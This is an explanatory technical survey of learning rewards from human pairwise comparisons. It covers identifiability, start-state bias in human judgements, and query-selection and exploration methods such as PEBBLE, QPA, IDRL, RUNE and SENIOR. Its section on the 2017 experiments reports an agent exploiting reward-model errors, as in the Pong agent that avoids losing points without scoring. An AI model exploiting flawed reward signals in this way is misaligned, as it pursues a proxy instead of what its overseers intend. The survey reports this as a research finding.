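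Noisy comparisons of all possible segments provably determine the reward of every transition except the impossible ones. The noise makes this possible. Suppose the owner compares one step on the rug with an empty segment, which has no reward, and picks the rug step 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that step must be worth 1 point. An owner who never made mistakes would pick it every time, whether it was worth 1 point or 10.

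Losing the sizes of the rewards matters when outcomes are uncertain. The learner might know that the owner prefers outcome A to B and B to C without knowing whether the owner prefers B to an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues therefore find that even error-free comparisons may not be enough to compute the best policy when outcomes are random.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires the exact probability of every answer, so the owner must be asked about each pair many times, and it depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. If the owner answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the 73% would fall to 71%, and a learner that ignored these random answers would value the rug step at 0.89 instead of 1. The theorem also allows segments of different lengths, which removes the earlier ambiguity over whether the same number of points had been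 added to every step.

Skalse and colleagues then consider a learner that can compare only complete trajectories from the environment's normal start states. The remaining ambiguity comes from transitions that the agent can never reach from those states and from potential shaping, which adds points for entering a state and subtracts them for leaving it. Ignoring discounting, suppose the robot gains 3 points whenever it enters cell 5 and loses 3 whenever it leaves. Every round trip from the charger has the same total as before, so comparing round trips cannot reveal the change.

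Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so it does no harm if the robot stays in the same environment. A learner without resets can also remove it by cutting its runs into segments, since a segment can end in cell 5. In principle, a learner that can explore everything within reach and cut its runs freely lacks only the transitions that are possible but unreachable.

### Which gaps matter for the task

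Suppose a closed door now separates cell 7 from the desk in cell 8. A resettable simulator can place the robot on the far side of the door, but the real robot cannot get there. The importance of a gap in the learner's knowledge depends on why the gap exists:

| Transition the learner knows nothing about | Corridor example | Could it affect the present task? | When could it matter later? |
|---|---|---|---|
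| Reachable but not yet visited | Driving onto the rug, for a robot that has never passed cell 3 | Yes | At any time |
| Possible but unreachable | Staying under the desk behind the closed door | No | If someone opens the door or starts the robot behind it |
| Impossible | Jumping from cell 5 to cell 7 in one step | No | If a new motor makes the jump possible |

A transition that can't be reached from the current start states doesn't affect any policy's expected reward, so the learner doesn't need to know its reward unless the start states or the dynamics change. But the robot may well need to go on the rug now, and a learner that stops exploring too early will never find out what the owner wants there.

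Skalse and colleagues say there are no guarantees if a new environment leads to very different states, because the learned reward in those states mostly reflects the learning algorithm's built-in assumptions. Reddy and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with a learned model in place of a simulator.

Smaller changes to the dynamics can also cause problems. For several other kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics have changed. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Comparisons of segments avoid much of this problem because they determine the reward of each possible transition separately, but they do not determine the reward of transitions that were impossible before the change.

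Features can reduce the loss, but only if the list of features is right. If the reward depends only on the rug and desk weights, answers about the rug in one corridor also apply in a longer corridor with a larger rug. The designer should therefore check whether the agent has varied each feature as well as whether it has visited each state.

### Estimating the loss for a particular task

A designer can put these ideas together as follows:

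1. List the candidate rewards and their probabilities, and choose an answer model.
2. Score pairs from the agent's recorded runs. Note the best information gain for each weight separately, since a good overall score can hide a weight that never varies.
3. Score synthesized pairs in the same way. If there is no simulator, estimate the largest difference in each feature that two real segments could have. This gives an optimistic figure.
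4. Compare the two results for each weight. A ratio of 11 suggests that the learner needs roughly ten times as many answers. If the gain from experience is zero, more answers will not help, and the agent has to explore.
5. Work out how much reward the robot could lose by not knowing the weight, both in its present task and after any changes the designer expects.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a way to do the last step. For each policy, they find the largest loss it could have under any reward function that fits the feedback. They then choose the policy for which this worst-case loss is smallest. This smallest worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for a given purpose. The purposes they list include planning in an environment with different dynamics.

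In the corridor, the worst-case loss from not knowing the desk weight is 0 while the door is closed, because no policy can reach the desk. Suppose someone opens the door, and the robot must either spend three steps under the desk or avoid it. If it goes there and the weight is −1, it scores −3 instead of 0. If it stays away and the weight is +1, it misses 3 points. Choosing at random with equal probability reduces the worst expected loss to 1.5 points, and the robot cannot do better without learning the weight. The designer can compare those 1.5 points with what it would take to build a simulator or open the door for a test run.

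### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have varied reset access alone. Such an experiment would need to keep the environment, the candidate rewards, the selection rule and the method of generating segments the same, and change only where segments can start. Several experiments come close, but each changes something else.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests learners with and without a resettable simulator, though they do not ask for comparisons. Instead, they observe which action an expert takes in each state they sample. The fairest comparison is between two methods that ignore what they have already learned. One samples all states and actions evenly, which requires a simulator, and the other explores from the normal start with random actions. The table also includes the paper's own method, AceIRL, which has no simulator but directs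 its exploration towards what it still needs to learn. The numbers are the average samples needed to bring a policy's regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 the worst:

| Environment | Simulator, even sampling | No simulator, random actions | No simulator, AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 142 |
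| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 48 |
| Random environments | 22 | 22 | 21 |

Without resets, the learner therefore needs anywhere from the same number of samples to 12 times as many, probably depending on how hard the states are to reach. In Four Paths, the agent has to follow long chains of states to see where they end, whereas random transitions take it to many different states without deliberate exploration. AceIRL avoids some of the extra samples in the harder environments. However, each sample is both an environment step and an expert answer, so the results do not measure how many extra answers a learner would need if it could take steps without querying the expert.

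Pace and colleagues measured how many answered comparisons each method needed to bring a policy within 20 points of the best on a 100-point scale. One method chose pairs from recorded trajectories by its uncertainty about the answer, and another ran new policies in the real environment. In a grid world, the first needed 66 answers and the second needed 32. The counts were 53 and 25 in a four-room maze, 71 and 36 with a simulated running robot, and 642 and 75 in a simulation of sepsis treatment.

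These savings do not measure the value of resets, because the second method also began every run from the environment's normal start. It had two other advantages: it chose policies that might be optimal, and it kept learning about the environment. The results do suggest that some of the loss comes from relying on old recordings, which a learner can avoid without resets if its agent can still act.

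*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) compares two versions of a learner that generate trajectories in the same way but differ in their control over the environment. Both sample plausible reward weights, train a policy for each and show the most informative pair of resulting trajectories. One version must use a fixed map, while the other, CRED, can also redesign the map, for example by turning grass into gravel. With ten simulated users, policies learned on the fixed grid map fell short of the best reward by an average of 4.5% on new maps, compared with 0.7% for CRED. On street maps, the shortfalls were 1.7% and 0.01%.

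Redesigning a map gives the learner more power than choosing a start state because it can create combinations of features that the original environment lacks. The new maps also tested transfer, where such variety should help most. Control over the environment was not always useful. When the researchers gave it to a learner that followed only its average estimate of the reward, the shortfall fell from 6.3% to 4.8% on the grid maps but rose from 0.6% to 3.5% on the street maps. To use this control well, a learner probably also needs policies that differ from each other.

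*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the method again, and the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for a moon lander, 0.979 for a robot that carries coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot. A learner that followed its average estimate in a fixed environment levelled off at around 0.6 and stopped producing informative queries after about eight rounds. The two-weight example would predict this for features that never vary. However, the correlation is computed over a grid of feature values, so it can count information that no good policy in the original environment would use.

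Simulated users can also make a query source look better than it is, because they compare every pair without error. In the delivery task, random trajectories on random maps did about as well as CRED when simulated users answered. Tung and colleagues also asked 25 people to answer six queries per task with each method. The median correlation for the delivery task was 0.57 with random trajectories and 0.78 with CRED, and people rated the random pairs as harder to compare. A designer who computes information gain for both experienced and synthesized pairs should therefore show a few of each to real people before trusting the ratio of the two gains.

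## Comparing segments that start in different states

Without resets, the two segments in a pair usually begin in different states. The owner's answer may then reflect where a segment began rather than how well the robot acted. If one segment shows the robot arriving at its charger and the other shows it setting off from the far end of the corridor, the owner may well pick the first, even if the robot drove perfectly in both.

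A learner can correct for this only if it has an accurate model of how people judge behaviour that stops partway through a task. Researchers use three main models, which all apply the Bradley-Terry rule to the difference between the two segments' scores but compute those scores differently.

### Three ways to score a segment

In this example, the corridor is longer, the wheels never slip, and the owner only wants the robot to get back to its charger quickly. Each step gives a reward of −1. The value of a state is the total reward the robot would collect from there if it acted optimally, so a state 8 steps from the charger has a value of −8.

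The summed-reward model counts only the rewards inside the segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this weakness with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Summed reward favours the first clip because nothing bad happens in it.

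The end-value model adds the value of the segment's last state. Under this model, people consider what will probably happen next, as they might when judging an unfinished game of chess. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) call this score the bootstrapped return and use the person's own estimate of the value, which may be wrong.

Knox and colleagues instead propose regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal play:

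regret = value of start state − (summed reward + value of end state)

Under this model, people prefer the segment with the lower regret. A perfect segment has a regret of 0 wherever it starts. The formula applies only when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its expected result, so driving towards the charger adds no regret even if the robot's wheels slip. Likewise, a bad action still adds regret if it happens to turn out well.

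The table shows the probability that the owner prefers segment A under each model. Distances are in steps from the charger, and every segment lasts two steps unless the table gives another length.

| Pair | Summed reward | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared: A goes from 10 to 8, B from 3 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Same start: A goes from 5 to 3, B from 5 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
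| Same end: A goes from 7 to 5, B from 3 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Same start and end: both go from 5 to 3, A in 2 steps and B in 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the first pair, A drives towards the charger and B drives away from it. Both take two steps, so their summed rewards are equal. The end-value scores are −10 for A and −7 for B, because B started so much closer to the charger that it still ends closer. The regrets are 0 for A and 4 for B.

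The last two models differ by exactly the difference in start values. A leads by 4 points under regret, but its start state is worth 7 points less than B's, so it trails by 3 under end value. When both segments start in the same state, the difference is 0 and the two models make the same prediction.

A common start can also protect a learner that uses the wrong model. Suppose the owner follows the end-value model and the learner fits summed reward. If the segments in each pair share a start, the learner can explain every answer by adding the resulting change in value to each step's reward. This is only potential shaping, so the learner can still find the right policy even if the owner's values are mistaken. This explanation fails when the starts differ. To fit the first pair in the table, the learner would have to give B's steps away from the charger more reward than A's steps towards it.

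The protection works only if the fitted reward can vary with the state each step leads to. Marklund and Van Roy describe two actions taken in the same state. The first earns 0 and happens to end in a state worth 1, while the second earns 0.5 and ends in a state worth −1. A person who follows the end-value model prefers the first segment 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough, a learner that credits only the action will conclude that the first action is better.

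### What people's answers show

Knox and colleagues tested the models with a delivery game. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It also loses points for fuel at each step. Participants learned these rewards, then compared pairs of three-step segments. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 of the 143 participants.

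The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the answers, using average log loss, where lower is better. A coin toss scores 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. Summed reward therefore typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 54%, and regret about 56%. This difference is small, especially since the researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models favour different segments.

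A more flexible model, which gives separate weights to the start value, the summed reward and the end value, shows more clearly how people treat the start state. Its loss was 0.55. With the weight on summed reward scaled to 1, the fitted weights were −0.53 for the start value and 0.94 for the end value. The start value would have a weight of −1 under pure regret and 0 under the end-value model. The participants therefore counted almost all of a segment's end value but subtracted only about half of its start value.

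If the corridor's owner used these scaled weights, they would prefer A 71% of the time in the table's first pair and 98% in the common-start pair. The bias is clearer when the robot drives perfectly in both segments. If one segment goes from 10 steps away to 8 and the other from 3 to 1, both have a regret of 0, but the owner would pick the second about 95% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the weights come from one small game in which people already knew the rewards.

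The choice of model also affected how well the learner did with few answers. Knox and colleagues divided the answers into smaller training sets and fitted a reward to each. With about 18 to 90 answers, fitting regret led to near-optimal driving more often than fitting summed reward. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. But summed reward did so only with extra pairs that the researchers had added to help it, such as pairs in which one segment finishes the task and the other does not. Without them, the policies learned with summed reward always did worse than driving at random.

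Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether a designer can get people to follow a chosen preference model. Showing people each segment's summed reward or regret shifted their answers towards that model, and so did training them to calculate these values. Showing the values isn't a practical remedy, because the designer would need to know the reward in advance.

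Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly shift answers towards regret. Each version had only nine participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

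People seemed to lean towards regret anyway. In one experiment, participants learned to calculate summed reward in one game and then answered questions about another. Summed reward still described their answers less well than regret described the answers of people without that training. This supports the earlier finding that people do more than add up rewards. But it provides little evidence about how people handle different starts, because the setup assumes that both segments begin in the same state. Under that assumption, regret and end value make identical predictions when outcomes are certain, as they are in most of these experiments.

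Newer methods have replaced plain summed reward, but no single alternative has become standard. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the end-value model. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret that accounts for future reward but assumes people know less about the environment than the regret model requires. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models and argues that people judge an unfinished segment by how they expect it to continue.

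### Shared end states

Marklund and Van Roy studied the end-value model with two simulated people on a grid of 25 cells. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but they gave different answers because one wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner fitted a reward and a value for each cell at the same time, and recovered the same reward from both people.

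Even on such a small grid, the learner needed roughly 15,000 answers to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It chose segments at random and learned about every cell separately, so a learner that selects its queries or generalizes between similar states might need far fewer.

Learning slowed further when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. When end values differ greatly, the answer can depend little on the rewards inside the segments. When all segments ended in the same state, the end values cancelled and learning sped up, most of all when the values were largest.

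A learner without resets can sometimes easily get two segments that end in the same state. If every run finishes at the charger, the last few steps of any two runs share an end state. The learner can also cut two runs at a state they both pass through and keep the parts before it. In a resettable simulator, the learner can easily start both segments in the same state but has to steer them to a common end.

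Comparing segments that end in the same state is less useful if people also consider where each segment began. The simulated people ignored the start state, but Knox and colleagues' participants partly corrected for it. For the same-end pair in the table, the probability that a person prefers A is 50% under the end-value model and 98% under the regret model.

### Why learning can work with different starts

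Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their segments "almost never start from the same state", but reply that the method learned successfully anyway, even though the human raters knew nothing about the algorithm. Different starts therefore need not prevent learning. The experiments had no comparison with common-start pairs, so they don't show how many extra answers different starts require. The runs with a simulated rater provide no evidence about the problem either, because that rater simply added up the true rewards.

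One possible explanation is that people judge partly by regret. If the corridor's owner judged only by regret, a learner that fitted summed reward could explain every answer by giving each step towards the charger 0 points and each step away −2. These are not the true rewards, but a robot that maximized them would still drive straight to the charger. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of error. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, with unlimited answers, the mistaken reward still ranks policies correctly if the person understands how the environment works. The ranking may be wrong if the person doesn't understand it.

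Fitting the end-value model is more robust. According to Marklund and Van Roy, given unlimited answers, it recovers a suitable reward whether people judge segments by summed reward or end value, and whatever they believe about the environment. If people judge by regret, it depends on their beliefs being correct, like the other models.

Marklund and Van Roy also cite Christiano and colleagues' results as evidence that people anticipate future rewards, because the learned reward functions gave credit to behaviour that usually came before high rewards. But Christiano and colleagues were discussing runs with 1,400 answers, all from the simulated rater. Their driving game is better evidence, because human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars.

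### Reducing the effect of the start state

The most direct remedy is to compare segments that start in the same state, taken either from the beginning of episodes or from states the agent visits more than once. The states don't always have to be identical, because only a difference in their values causes the confusion. For example, two places equally far from the charger would work. The learner can use its current value estimates to find such pairs, though these estimates will be poor early in training.

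A designer can check whether matching start states is worth the effort by showing people two segments in which the agent acts equally well from different starts. If people consistently prefer the segment with the better start, the learner should not treat their other answers as judgements of behaviour alone.

Longer segments also help, because the head start stays the same while the effects of good and bad actions accumulate. Suppose the first pair in the table lasts four steps instead of two, so that A goes from 10 steps away to 6 and B from 3 to 7. The end-value model now gives A a probability of 73% instead of 5%. All three models make the same prediction for complete runs from a common start if outcomes are certain and nothing more can happen after the end.

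However, people need longer to watch these segments. Christiano and colleagues estimate that comparing whole trajectories takes about ten times as much human time per answer as comparing short clips. It is also harder to tell which steps led to the answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still compares whole trajectories, because labelling short segments by summed reward would not match how people judge them.

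A "cannot compare" option lets people reject pairs that make no sense to them. It differs from "about equal", which means that the two scores are close. Christiano and colleagues discard "cannot compare" answers and record "about equal" as an even split. Knox and colleagues likewise discard "can't tell" answers. The option keeps the learner from fitting guesses, but it doesn't stop someone from confidently picking the robot nearer the charger.

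For pairs that the learner cannot match, it can fit a value term along with the reward. A model with only an end value still ignores any correction people make for the start. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a start term, which would make the model similar to the flexible one that best fitted Knox and colleagues' data. Each extra term gives the learner more to estimate from the same answers. The regret model also needs more computing time, because the optimal values change whenever the reward estimate does. Knox and colleagues avoid re-solving the task each time by estimating these values from a set of policies prepared in advance.

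## Choosing queries from the agent's own experience

A learner without resets can ask only about behaviour that the agent has already produced, so it has to keep collecting behaviour between questions. Most methods use the same loop:

1. Act. The agent runs its current policy and stores the trajectories.
2. Cut. The learner cuts the trajectories into segments, usually one or two seconds long.
3. Score. The learner samples many pairs of segments and estimates how useful an answer about each pair would be.
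4. Ask. A person compares the segments in the best pairs.
5. Refit. The learner fits its reward model to all the answers so far.
6. Train. The agent adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
7. Repeat. The new policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

The pool of possible pairs is usually enormous, so the learner scores only a sample. Ten runs of 1,000 steps, for example, contain about 45 million pairs of 50-step segments, though even a pool that large can lack variety.

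Each pool also depends on the earlier answers, because those answers determine the reward model, which determines where the agent goes next. A learner can therefore get better queries by choosing more carefully from the pool, or by changing the agent's behaviour to improve the pool.

### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues run the parts of this loop in parallel, so the agent keeps training while people answer. Their reward model is a neural network that takes observations and actions directly as input, without hand-designed features. Computing a full probability distribution over such networks is impractical, so they train an ensemble of several networks to predict the same answers, each on its own random sample of those answers, drawn with replacement. The networks' predictions tend to agree only where the answers are enough to determine them.

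The learner samples many pairs of segments from the agent's latest behaviour. Each network predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first segment, and the learner selects as queries the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance across the networks.

Suppose the corridor learner has three networks. Two of them predict that the owner wants the rug vacuumed, and the third predicts the opposite. The table compares the variance with two other scores, treating the three networks as equally likely to be right:

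| Pair | Predictions | Variance | Entropy of the average prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps on the rug, or none | 88%, 88%, 12% | 0.13 | 0.95 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Two identical segments | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The rug pair, once all three networks agree | 88%, 88%, 88% | 0 | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Variance and information gain both favour the rug pair while the networks disagree, and both score the identical segments 0. When the predictions are all near 50%, the information gain in bits is about 2.9 times the variance. Entropy has the same flaw as volume removal, because it ranks the identical segments first.

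The approximation is weaker when the predictions are lopsided, because variance then understates the pair's value. A few networks are also a rough substitute for a probability distribution. Christiano and colleagues call their rule crude and say they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of information.

### What the method achieved in 2017

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Their training was less stable, though, and each task had only one run with human answers. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated rater's answers to equally efficient. But for a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

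The results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers per game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on only 3,300 simulated answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, but in Space Invaders and Breakout, no number of simulated answers tested was enough to match it. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to clear the first level, which Christiano and colleagues suggest may be because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers played better than the one trained on the true reward because people rewarded partial progress.

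The experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time each, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. The researchers also taught two robots tricks for which no reward function existed. One learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, and the other learned to run on one leg from 800, each in under an hour.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using simulated answers. Two of these tests concern the choice of queries:

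- Choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing them by disagreement in some tasks.
- Asking all the questions at the start of training sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent could learn to avoid losing points without learning to score them, which produced extremely long rallies.

The Pong result is easier to explain. Early clips show a beginner's play, so the answers provide little information about what a more skilled agent will do. As the agent improves, it reaches situations where nobody has checked the reward model, and it can exploit any errors there. Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

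A third test shortened each segment to a single step, and getting the same results this way would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer segments gave the learner more information per segment but less per frame, and cutting them below one or two seconds saved little of the raters' time.

In 2017, the evidence for requesting comparisons throughout training was much stronger than the evidence for selecting them by disagreement. Later results gave more support to selection by disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that selection by uncertainty seems to beat random selection in many experiments. But the benefit depends on the task: in *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that both disagreement and entropy beat random selection for a four-legged walker, but gave no extra benefit in two simpler locomotion tasks.

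Entropy did well there even though it can favour identical segments. One reason may be that the simulated rater could rank nearly equal segments without guessing.

### Staying close to the current policy

The agents in the 2017 experiments learned only from their most recent behaviour and then discarded it. This made them robust to a changing reward model, but they needed a lot of experience. PEBBLE stores the agent's experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. The stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them each time it refits the reward model.

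This change greatly reduced the number of answers the agent needed. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE performed as well on three locomotion tasks as the same reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the true reward. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented the 2017 method with a newer algorithm. Even with more answers, this version did not match the newer algorithm trained on the true reward.

But a replay buffer also makes it easy to ask about outdated behaviour. It includes the agent's earliest attempts, which a selection rule may pick because they are unusual. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem with an agent that has to cross a 10-by-10 square quickly. Random selection and disagreement-based selection both tended to pick segments from places that the current policy no longer visited. The answers may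 have made the reward model more accurate overall, but they did little to improve the policy. Asking about the most recent behaviour led to much faster learning.

The QPA method usually keeps only the agent's ten latest trajectories as its query pool and picks pairs from them at random. It needs just one reward network because it doesn't measure disagreement between networks. QPA beat PEBBLE on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks with the same number of simulated answers.

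The choice of queries accounts for only part of this improvement. QPA also draws half of the agent's training samples from recent behaviour and cuts each answered pair into 20 shorter ones to get more training data for the reward model. When Hu and colleagues added these changes to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, but the method also needed the recent training samples to succeed.

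They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, in case old behaviour contained something valuable. Performance fell on the locomotion tasks they tested. Old behaviour earns high reward only by chance, so most of those queries were wasted.

Age is only a rough guide to relevance, because an agent may return to something it did long ago. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, instead measure how likely the current policy would be to take the same actions:

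relevance of a trajectory = sum over its steps of log(probability of the action under the current policy)

If the corridor robot's policy now chooses "right" 90% of the time and "left" 5% of the time, a run of three rights scores −0.3 and a run of three lefts scores −9.0. The learner ignores trajectories with below-average scores and samples higher-scoring ones more often among the rest, so an old run to the right can still supply queries.

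Neither method helps an agent that has never done anything informative. If the robot's ten latest runs all stayed in cells 0 to 3, staying close to the current policy guarantees more questions that yield 0 bits, so the agent needs some other incentive to visit the rug.

### Asking what separates the candidate policies

A learner can also consider policies that might turn out to be best, whether or not the agent follows them now. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a policy's expected return depends on where it goes:

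expected return = sum over states of (expected number of visits × reward)

When the learner subtracts one policy's return from another's, the reward of any state that both visit equally often cancels out. In one example, a robot can make four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. A learner that tried to reduce its uncertainty about every item would ask four questions instead of two.

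Their method, IDRL, repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the learner's current probability distribution and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
4. Update the probabilities and, if there is enough computing time, the candidate policies.

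The second step uses the difference in return because two policies can be very different and still equally good. Trying to find out which is better would then waste answers.

One test used a simulated swimmer and a four-legged robot, each of which had to move forward and stop at a goal. The table shows how far the resulting policies fell short of the best return after 20 questions, so lower numbers are better:

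| Method | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, one set of candidate policies throughout | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, new candidates for every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing queries to learn about the whole reward worked no better than choosing them at random. IDRL did much better, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. All the methods chose from behaviour that the same exploration policy had produced along the whole course, so the improvement came from better selection rather than better exploration. However, the simulated expert in this test rated single clips instead of comparing pairs.

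Comparisons gave less consistent results. With 1,400 simulated answers on each of eight standard tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster on average, but it did worse than random selection in a few tasks, including one with a running robot. It also took about 80 hours per run, compared with 20 for the simpler methods. IDRL drew some queries from its candidate policies' behaviour, which usually helped. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from which queries were available.

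Running the candidate policies can solve the corridor robot's problem. Some of the sampled rewards will make the rug worth visiting, so the policies trained on them should learn to drive there, and their runs provide the missing segments. This requires extra steps in the environment, which Lindner and colleagues assume are easy to collect. They also warn that the learned reward may not transfer well to other environments, because the learner's queries cover only what affects the present choice.

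### Steering the agent towards useful experience

Trained candidate policies are expensive, and at the start of training there are no answers to guide them. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration during which nobody answers any questions. For 10,000 steps, the agent receives an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already seen:

exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest recorded state)

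Suppose the corridor robot has visited cells 0 to 3 many times and nothing beyond them. If we ignore its charge, the robot would earn a bonus of log 4 (about 1.4) for reaching cell 7, but log 1 (0) for reaching cell 4. As the recorded states spread out, the bonus keeps pushing the agent towards unfamiliar ones. The first questions can then show varied and purposeful movement, which is easier to judge than the twitching of an untrained robot.

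In a test with the four-legged walker, this pre-training made learning faster and improved the final policy. It also improved the reimplemented 2017 method on two of three tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit to the more diverse behaviour shown to the teacher. But pre-training also gives the agent a policy that can already move, and the experiment did not separate this effect from that of better questions.

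PEBBLE also trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 human answers, compared with 900 for the same trick in 2017. In both cases, the researchers gave the answers. The two methods differ in many ways, so the reduction can't be attributed to any one difference.

Novelty alone is a poor guide in a large environment, because most unfamiliar states have nothing to do with the task. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RUNE, which sends the agent to places where the reward itself is uncertain. RUNE uses the ensemble's disagreement while the agent is acting as well as when choosing questions:

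training reward = average predicted reward + β × spread of the predictions

β sets the strength of the bonus and shrinks during training, so the agent explores less and less. The right value is hard to know in advance. Suppose one network predicts a reward of +1 for a step on the rug and two predict −1. The average is −0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.94. With β at 0.05, a step on the rug is still worth −0.29, so the robot stays away. It would need a β above 0.35 to find the rug attractive.

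An uncertain reward may also have nothing to do with the task. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, mapped where a simulated robot arm went while it was learning to lock a door. With RUNE, the arm showed no obvious tendency to explore around the lock. Their own method gives a bonus for states that people seem to like but the agent rarely visits:

exploration bonus = (how common the state is in the preference data) / (how common it is in the agent's experience)

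The method rescales this ratio to lie between 0 and 1. Within 200,000 steps, the arm was concentrating on the area around the lock.

The preference-guided bonus can draw the corridor robot back to the rug after the owner has seen and liked a clip of it there, but it gives the robot little reason to look for a rug that has never appeared in a query. PEBBLE's pre-training therefore complements the bonus, and Ni and colleagues use both.

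### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ni and colleagues also changed how the learner chooses pairs. It first keeps the 30% of sampled pairs in which the robot's gripper moves around most, then chooses those in which the two main directions of movement differ most. This filters out clips in which the robot hardly moves, which can have a high uncertainty score but are hard for people to judge.

They compared the full method, SENIOR, with five others on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using either 250 or 1,000 answers per task. They built one version on PEBBLE and another on MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates predict people's answers. The table shows the average success rates:

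| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| RUNE with MRN | 59% | 70% |
| SENIOR with PEBBLE | 76% | 86% |
| SENIOR with MRN | 88% | 97% |

Better queries and better exploration each improved on MRN, and using both worked best. In the door-locking task, SENIOR with MRN succeeded almost every time after 250 answers, while the other methods needed at least 1,000.

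QPA's average was no higher than PEBBLE's, but its results varied a lot between tasks. It reached 90% at locking a door but only 28% at unlocking one, where PEBBLE reached 52%. Hu and colleagues had reported that QPA performed well at door unlocking. Selecting recent behaviour therefore doesn't reliably improve results by itself, at least in robot-arm tasks where few queries are answered.

Feng and colleagues combine relevance to the current policy with two other filters. They discard every pair on which all their reward networks favour the same segment, then rank the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. For the rug pair above, this gap is 0.76. They argue that the gap works better than variance-like measures when the ensemble is small. Finally, they group the remaining pairs by their predicted differences in reward at each step and ask about one pair from each group.

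DUO beat PEBBLE, RUNE, MRN, QPA and SURF on most of the seven tasks, though QPA did slightly better with a simulated running robot. In a door-opening task with a budget of several thousand answers, all the methods ended up about equally good, but DUO used only about 2,760 answers. In SENIOR's door-opening comparison, which used 1,000 answers, SENIOR with MRN reached 100% while the other methods finished between 38% and 60%. Careful selection seems to matter most when answers are scarce.

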